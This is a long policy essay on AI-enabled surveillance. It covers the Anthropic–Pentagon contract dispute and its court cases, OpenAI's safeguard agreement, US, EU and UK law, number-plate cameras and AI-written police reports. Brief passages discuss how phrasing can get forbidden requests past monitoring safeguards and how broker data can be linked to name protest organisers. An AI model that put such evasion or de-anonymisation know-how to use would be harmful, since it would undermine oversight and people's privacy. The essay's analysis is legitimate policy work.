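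Barak described several limits in the agreement. The Pentagon and OpenAI had explicitly agreed that nobody would use the models for mass surveillance of Americans, including by analysing commercially available data. Agencies can buy such personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, and Barak noted that governments sometimes use these purchases to "launder" surveillance. For the time being, OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and its leaders had promised to announce any change. The contract did not cover the FBI or ICE. It also prohibited using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons, though Barak doubted that anyone would have used a large cloud-based model to control a lethal drone anyway.

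The agreement did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. Barak thought that starting without the intelligence agencies partly reduced this danger, and that spying on a country's own citizens was worse because a government has so much power over them.

Barak considered the technical safeguards more important than the wording. OpenAI would build its own safety software around the model and send its engineers to work with the military. If this works, OpenAI will have some ability to notice and stop forbidden uses, which Anthropic lacked. Barak argued that the safeguards don't have to be perfect, because surveillance has to happen on a large scale to count as mass surveillance.

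Suppose a safeguard detects only one forbidden request in a thousand, and an agency profiles 10,000 people with one request for each. If each request is detected independently of the others, the probability that none is detected is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

In practice, the requests would not be independent, because wording that gets one past the safeguard will probably work for the other 9,999. An official could also use the model once, to write a program that sorts the files without any more help from AI. Hall's tests of routine software requests suggest this is a real weakness.

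Barak's own example points to another weakness. He imagined AI agents replacing the staff of the American tax agency, whose leaders could then order investigations of their political enemies on a large scale. A human official who reads the news might notice who was being audited, but an AI agent that sees only one file may have no way of knowing why someone chose it, even if the agent is perfectly aligned.

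The agreement itself is also open to doubt. The exclusion of intelligence agencies was temporary, and the promise to announce a change does not prevent one. The Pentagon's draft request for models that rarely refuse, which OpenAI says it rejected, is also hard to reconcile with Barak's reliance on safeguards that could refuse.

Barak accepted that it was too soon to "declare victory". He hoped the publicity would persuade AI companies to treat mass surveillance as they treat biological weapons and cyberattacks, with standard tests, regular tracking and public information about the process. He considered AI-enabled threats to democracy at least as catastrophic as biological weapons. This is a stronger claim about surveillance than Buck Shlegeris's "at least 10% as important".

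Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They did so in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same customer. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". These employees were a tiny fraction of the industry, and the warning in Lin's court was about punishing a company for its opinions as much as about surveillance.

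### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
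| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |

On 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation while the case continued, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. As MeriTalk explained, the two decisions left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other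 agencies.

In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She reasoned that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public criticism, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his memorandum about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

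The government could still have won by showing that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not convinced. The prohibitions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance after an 18-month investigation. Michael had continued to negotiate after calling Anthropic hostile in his own memorandum. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model, in sensitive work.

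Lin also found that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond, and that the law was meant for covert sabotage, not for a company that openly refuses a contract term. The government conceded that it had no legal basis to forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

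Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into the model, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate", which Anthropic argued implied bad intentions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority read the word simply as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, Anthropic's motives were irrelevant.

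Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). In her view, Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor would count as a risk if it was willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

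The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and an American company that refuses a contract term is more plausibly "any person" than "an adversary". The wording doesn't explain their disagreement about free speech. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential term.

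Both explanations may be partly right. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had said nothing in public. But Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, pointed out that the government could simply have stopped buying it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It didn't need to order contractors to cut all ties with the company. Lin's explanation accounts much better for that order and the insults that came with it.

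The majority's reasoning could also affect OpenAI. If Barak's safeguards worked as he hoped, they would stop the military from using a model in certain ways. The Pentagon had accepted them, but if it later decided they were unreasonable, OpenAI might meet the same definition of a supply chain risk. A supplier would face less of this risk if it relied on a promise it couldn't enforce, but that promise would be less useful to the public.

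Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic accused the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and argued that it had received less protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations, which are entitled to notice before the government designates them. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in force.

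### What one company can show about a field

Anthropic knew about the threatened designation when it refused. It later told the court that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue. It also said they could reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the dispute, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

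The actual losses were probably much smaller. Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, and the government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring. The refusal may also have attracted customers and staff who admired it. But Amodei could not have known how the courts would rule, and a decision that risks billions of dollars is better evidence of a company's priorities than a survey answer or a statement of principles.

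The refusal is strong evidence that the leaders of at least one company with roots in the safety community did not want AI used for mass surveillance of Americans. But it also covered autonomous weapons, and the court record doesn't show that surveillance was the company's main concern, or which of the two prohibitions mattered more to its leaders.

The same record gives some support to the claim about use, because Anthropic's rules still let agencies analyse foreign intelligence with Claude. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans did not protect anyone in another country whose messages ended up in that analysis.

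Anthropic's executives made the decision, so it doesn't show what the whole field thinks, any more than OpenAI's agreement does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ many people who work on AI safety, and their companies remained on good terms with the Pentagon. Barak's essay and the employees' briefs are slightly better evidence about individual researchers, because they came from people whose employers had made a different choice, but these people volunteered their views and may not be typical.

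Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Civil rights groups and libertarians have supplied many of the arguments against AI safety, but here they backed a safety company against the government, which they could do without agreeing with it about rogue AI.

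## 2025 to 2026: Who sets the limits on police and surveillance uses

The Pentagon still had other AI suppliers after Anthropic's refusal. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). A company can therefore keep to its own limits without preventing the surveillance it objects to. Limits can also come from government contract terms, legislation, the courts, or researchers who refuse to do the work.

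| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can check compliance | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company usage policy | The company, at any time | The company, if it can see how customers use the model | The company can cut the customer off |
| Procurement terms | The agency and the supplier, though the agency can also find another supplier | Both parties and government auditors | Either party can end the contract or sue, but the people under surveillance usually can't |
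| Legislation and court rulings | Legislatures and higher courts | Judges, regulators and official inspectors | Courts can exclude evidence, award damages or stop a programme |
| Researchers' own refusal | Each researcher | Nobody outside the workplace | Nothing, and the employer can give the work to someone else |

Usage policies are the easiest limits to change. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use without an announcement. They are also hard to enforce on classified systems, where Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude. A supplier can go to court to enforce a contract, but a person whose data the agency analyses isn't a party to it and will probably never read it. Researchers have most influence when many of them refuse together. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven won a pledge on weapons and surveillance that lasted nearly seven years.

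Legislation is the only one of the four that can bind every agency and supplier at once. US legislation, however, leaves a large gap for data that the government buys.

### What "lawful" leaves open

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that AI contracts needed no further restriction because the law and the department's own policies already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security points out that this protection depends on what counts as surveillance. The government doesn't count foreign intelligence programmes that pick up Americans' messages along with foreigners'. It also doesn't count data it buys from brokers, since it hasn't forced anyone to hand the data over, so an official can sincerely promise never to conduct mass surveillance and still buy the location records of millions of people.

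The dispute with Anthropic was partly about such purchases. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted permission to collect and analyse "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", including their locations and web browsing. The Spokesman-Review, also citing the Times, reports that Anthropic had agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If that is right, the company accepted surveillance governed by a dedicated statute and court but refused the bulk analysis of purchased data, which has no statute or court of its own.

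What counts as "lawful" can also change. Many of the rules for intelligence agencies are executive orders and internal policies, which a president can rewrite without Congress. In June 2026, the Trump administration replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties but doesn't specify how. A separate 2024 framework directs intelligence agencies to take more care with "sensitive" purchased data, but it doesn't name location data as sensitive. It also lets each agency decide whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans.

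Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) concluded that letting the Pentagon do anything legal would give it sweeping discretion, because Congress had set no clear limits. An agency's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret the rules, often in secret. People who never learn that an agency searched their data can't challenge that interpretation in court.

### From a phone app to a list of names

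An agency that wants to know who might organise the next protest against immigration raids could buy phone location records from a broker. Apps collect these records and pass them to the broker with an advertising identifier, a code that distinguishes each phone without naming its owner. The agency could buy a month of records for the whole city and pick out the phones that were near the last two demonstrations. The place where each phone stays overnight is probably its owner's home, and property records or a voter roll can supply the name.

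Browsing data from another broker can show what the person reads, and social media can show what they think, even if they use a false name. The journalist James Ball (2026) notes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that logging in to a delivery service with an X account just once may be enough to connect the account to a real identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) gives the example of a person who visits a mosque's website, follows its social media accounts and carries a phone that is nearby during services. Together, these records reveal the person's religion, even though none of them proves much alone.

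Intelligence agencies combined data like this long before language models, mostly by matching something two datasets shared, such as a phone number. A language model can sometimes identify a person without such a match. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and identified some participants in a set of interviews even though the publisher had removed identifying details. An analyst can then ask an open question, such as who in the data is likely to join a protest. The answer may be wrong, but the analyst has some reason to act on it, because ignoring a real threat usually brings more blame than investigating a harmless person.

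The US Army did a similar job by hand during the Vietnam War. It ran about 1,500 agents, who infiltrated civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed the programme in 1970. An agency that can do the same work with a few dozen analysts has fewer people who might expose it.

The Pentagon admits to buying commercial data but hasn't disclosed how much. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. These reports are good evidence of large purchases, but they don't show that anyone has used a language model on the data to find protesters. Ball presents his account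 of such an operation as hypothetical, although he argues that all the necessary technology already exists.

### Where US law requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police need a warrant from a judge for most serious intrusions. For many years courts held that people lost this protection for records they had given to a third party, such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required the government to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history.

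*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three, went further. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, the police used a "geofence" warrant, which is a warrant for a company's data on every phone in a certain area at a certain time. The Court held that even a few hours of location data from a company like Google are protected, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

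| What the agency wants | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| To listen to an American's phone calls in a criminal case | Yes |
| To make a phone company or Google hand over location history | Generally yes, after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* |
| To buy similar location data from a broker | Agencies say no, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it |
| To buy web browsing records | Agencies say no |
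| To read public social media posts | No |
| To photograph one number plate on a public road | Almost certainly not |
| To search a month of linked number-plate photographs | Unsettled |
| To collect a foreigner's messages abroad, including those exchanged with Americans | No |

Agencies argue that *Carpenter* concerned data the government had compelled a company to produce, and that buying records, as an ordinary business could, compels nobody. Civil liberties groups reply that such purchases violate the Fourth Amendment, as *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports. *Chatrie* helps their case because the Court reasoned from what location data can reveal, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and purchased records reveal just as much.

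Most of these rules govern how an agency obtains data, and far fewer limit how it may query the data afterward. This gap mattered less when a dataset on millions of people was too large for anyone to read. Language models have mainly changed what an agency can learn from data it already has, so a court that considers only collection will miss most of their effect.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which has similar provisions, is pending. EPIC wants Congress to stop such purchases before it renews Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also thinks AI has made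 stopping them more urgent.

None of these bills would do much for people outside the United States. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* notes that most international agreements make an exception for national security, and that other countries seem poorly prepared for AI-enabled surveillance by a foreign state.

### Congress, officials or vendors

EFF backed Anthropic in court but thinks limits on surveillance should never have depended on the company. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to settling people's exposure to surveillance in "closed-door contract negotiations" between the military and an AI company. EFF wants Congress to protect privacy by statute, so that people no longer rely on the "whims of private companies". A statute would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and it wouldn't lapse when a company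 changed its chief executive. EFF argues that until Congress acts, companies must be free to set their own limits without punishment.

As in the Anthropic dispute, the government also argues that such decisions belong to elected leaders, who answer to the public, rather than to companies. On the practical side, The Spokesman-Review notes that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored openly available data about adversaries.

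Under both positions, a vendor shouldn't make the final decision, but they differ on whether the public's representatives have already made it. On purchased data they mostly haven't, because one chamber of Congress voted for restrictions and the other didn't vote. An official who relies on that inaction to buy millions of location records has only a weak claim to be carrying out a democratic decision. EFF has the better argument here, although its remedy requires legislation that Congress has failed to pass for years.

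Congress might instead expressly allow agencies to analyse purchased data. A company could still reasonably decline to sell its product, but it could no longer argue that it was filling a gap left by outdated law.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

The European Union has put many more of its limits into law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several uses. Four of the bans directly affect the police and have applied since 2 February 2025.

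- Police may not use real-time biometric identification, such as face recognition on live camera footage, in public places, with three exceptions. They may search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes.
- Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime on the basis of profiling or personality traits alone.
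- Nobody may build a face recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
- Nobody may use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions, religion or certain other sensitive characteristics.

Even for the three exceptions, a member state must first pass a law that allows live face recognition, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

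The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions about people based on "profiling alone". It does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime, and it generally does not cover programs that forecast where burglaries will happen.

The police analyst's list of likely protest organisers might not fall under any of these four bans in the EU AI Act. Organising a lawful protest isn't a crime, so the list doesn't predict an offence, and a language model that infers someone's politics from their posts doesn't use biometric data. European data protection law and the right to assemble could still make the list illegal.

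The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Barez and colleagues complain that this clause leaves the area open to interpretation. In principle the exclusion is limited, because a system that serves both an intelligence service and the police is still covered for its police work. But the government first decides whether the exclusion applies, and outsiders may not know that the system exists.

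Many other police uses are legal but "high-risk", including profiling suspects during an investigation and searching recorded footage for a face. For these, the Act requires accuracy tests, human oversight and automatic logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, police forces must obey the bans but not yet most of the duties. Companies that develop general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting how their models work.

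A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a police force that breaks the same ban may pay nothing.

### Britain's intelligence agencies

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, examines the kind of work that the EU Act leaves out. The London campaign group found that British intelligence agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, find key facts in very large datasets, judge people's attitudes and build profiles. It had to infer this from procurement notices, public speeches, leaks and what agencies in other countries do, so the report is more reliable about what the law allows than about what the agencies are doing.

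The British agencies can claim exemptions from parts of data protection, human rights and equality law, which leaves the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 as the main limit. Unlike American law, the Act requires them to get a warrant, signed by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine a large dataset about mostly innocent people, generally even if they bought it. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

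But one warrant can cover a dataset on millions of people, and Privacy International argues that the Act has serious gaps on AI. It recommends stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses, especially automated decisions. It also compares the new tools' effect on surveillance to the spread of unencrypted internet use in the 1990s, when agencies suddenly had far more to read. Computer Weekly described research showing that people in Britain generally accept security agencies' use of personal data for operations, but not the sharing of that data with political parties or companies.

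### Number-plate cameras

Local police are easier to observe than spies, and American towns have argued publicly about Flock's cameras for more than a year. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told a Senate subcommittee in September that Flock's network records more than 20 billion number plates a month, or about 57 for every person in the country (*Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, 2026). He said AI had made a previously unusable mass of data searchable, so an officer could find out which doctor, church or political meetings a driver visits. According to the ACLU, Flock's software also looks for "suspicious" patterns of movement, so it can suggest suspects to the police as well as help find them.

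Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), by contrast, argues that its cameras take separate still images at fixed places and don't continuously track anyone. This is a fair description of one camera. Coin Center's *Flock is different* agrees that a single photograph of a plate is almost certainly not a search, but asks whether that changes when thousands of agencies link their cameras.

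A short limit on how long the police keep images hides people's habits much better than it hides single trips, unless somebody saves the results every week. Marlow gives the example of an alcoholic who stays away from a support group that meets every Tuesday at a church, for fear that the cameras will reveal the weekly visits. Thirty days of images include four or five Tuesdays, enough to show a routine, but seven days include only one, and a single visit to a church could have many explanations. At 57 scans a month, the average person would still appear about 13 times in a week of data.

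TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that Flock has cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers can keep their old settings. The company promises to require a case code for most searches, detect misuse automatically, and let towns block other agencies' immigration searches. It supports independent audits but opposes requiring warrants, which it says would burden officers and make the cameras much less useful.

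Emily Grimmius of the Libertas Institute, a policy group in Utah, answered that warrants can prevent abuses that audits find only afterwards. She is working on a state bill that would require a warrant except in emergencies. Her argument is strongest for searches that reconstruct a person's movements. The emergency exception matters because waiting for a judge makes less sense when an officer has just seen a kidnapper drive away.

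Several bills before Congress would limit the use of license plate cameras. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would require written approval before a search, regular audits and deletion of data after ten days, and would keep face recognition out of the cameras. The Ban Flock Act, from Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would bar the federal government from using such cameras, deny federal money to states that deploy them and let people sue the federal government. *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026) describes a proposal from Representative Greg Steube to require most federal agencies to get a warrant before searching the networks. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January will lapse.

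No single safeguard would fix everything that has gone wrong. Five Indianapolis police officers were arrested in September over searches that allegedly tracked people they knew. Audits are well suited to catching that kind of misuse. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman, spent 13 days in jail because her car was the same model as one that suspects had used. She needed somebody to check the match before arresting her. A shorter retention period wouldn't have helped, and a judge might well have approved the search.

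*Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that dozens of cities have cancelled their Flock contracts. Cancelling a contract is quicker than passing a law but easier to get around. Some police departments switched from Flock to another camera company, and in Dayton, Minnesota, two Flock cameras reappeared after the city had ended its contract.

### Police reports written by AI

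Another police tool, software that writes reports, relies much more on language models. Axon, which also makes body cameras, sells Draft One, which produces a first draft from the camera's audio. Some companies say such software cuts the time spent on reports by 80 to 90 per cent. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Jon Peha, notes that many officers spend hours a day on reports, so the savings would be very large if the companies are right.

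An invented sentence in a police report can do a lot of damage, because prosecutors use reports to decide whom to charge and insurers use them to settle claims. Officers also reread their reports before giving evidence months later, and one who has forgotten the details may repeat the model's mistake under oath, believing it to be true. Peha also warns that a report might leave things out, contain bias or leak confidential information.

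The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and most can't test the software themselves. Peha proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, run evaluations and publish the results, so that each department can decide whether to buy a tool and how to train its officers. A 2025 California law requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft, which lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed.

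This comes close to the missing step in Chen's argument, where an official body tests a tool and police forces buy it because of the result. The evaluations could lead to more policing, since Peha expects departments either to save money or to give officers more time for other work. They could also persuade departments not to buy the tools. Either way, research on why models invent facts would be directly useful to the police and to anyone a false report might send to prison.

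### What safety researchers could contribute

Safety researchers already test models for dangerous behaviour, and they could test police software in much the same way, by measuring how often a report includes made-up details or whether a risk score depends on race. Barez and colleagues also want audit logs with cryptographic proofs, which would let an inspector confirm that a record of searches is genuine without seeing the private data. They answer the objection that policy matters more than technology by pointing out that many regulators cannot check whether a secret system obeys the rules.

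That is a good answer where rules exist, but an auditor who examines a legal programme of data purchases will simply report that it is legal. Courts can also sometimes decide cases without the technology. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a secret system for predicting welfare fraud, partly because the government wouldn't explain how it worked. The judges could decide that the public had been told too little without understanding the model themselves.

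A second contribution is software that reveals less. Differential privacy adds random noise to a database's answers. By the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, and nobody can learn much about one person from one answer. The protection weakens with repeated questions, and after fifty such answers the guaranteed limit is *e* to the power 5, or about 148.

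Differential privacy works well for a health department that wants to know how many people in a district have diabetes. It is useless to an agency that wants the names of protest organisers, because it is designed to hide information about individuals. Such an agency won't adopt it unless the law requires it. Barez and colleagues accept that no privacy technique can stop a government from installing mandatory cameras. Critics add that safeguards may make systems that shouldn't exist look respectable. Barez and colleagues agree that some uses should be banned, and argue that safeguards reduce harm while people debate the rest.

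Researchers could also build tools for the people under surveillance, such as an app that subtly alters photographs so that face recognition fails, or software that disguises patterns in a person's internet traffic. The state could improve its software to overcome these tools, but Barez and colleagues argue that even a partial loss of accuracy makes repression more expensive. They cite Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, as a cheap tool that shifted some power to citizens. But individuals would have to protect themselves, and those with the least time and technical skill would benefit least. Criminals can also use these tools, and police forces will surely raise that objection.

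Finally, developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights survive for now only through "the good fortune of incompetence". A model that refused unlawful orders could offer some of the protection that reluctant human analysts once provided.

In Hall's tests, models rarely objected to routine work on authoritarian software, which shows how difficult this would be in practice. Someone must also decide what is unlawful. If the developer decides, a private company's reading of the law could obstruct an elected government, and the D.C. Circuit has already allowed the Pentagon to treat trained-in restrictions as a supply chain risk. If the agency decides, the model will refuse only what the agency's lawyers have forbidden. It would refuse an illegal wiretap, but it would search a city's purchased location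 records for protesters if those lawyers considered the search legal.
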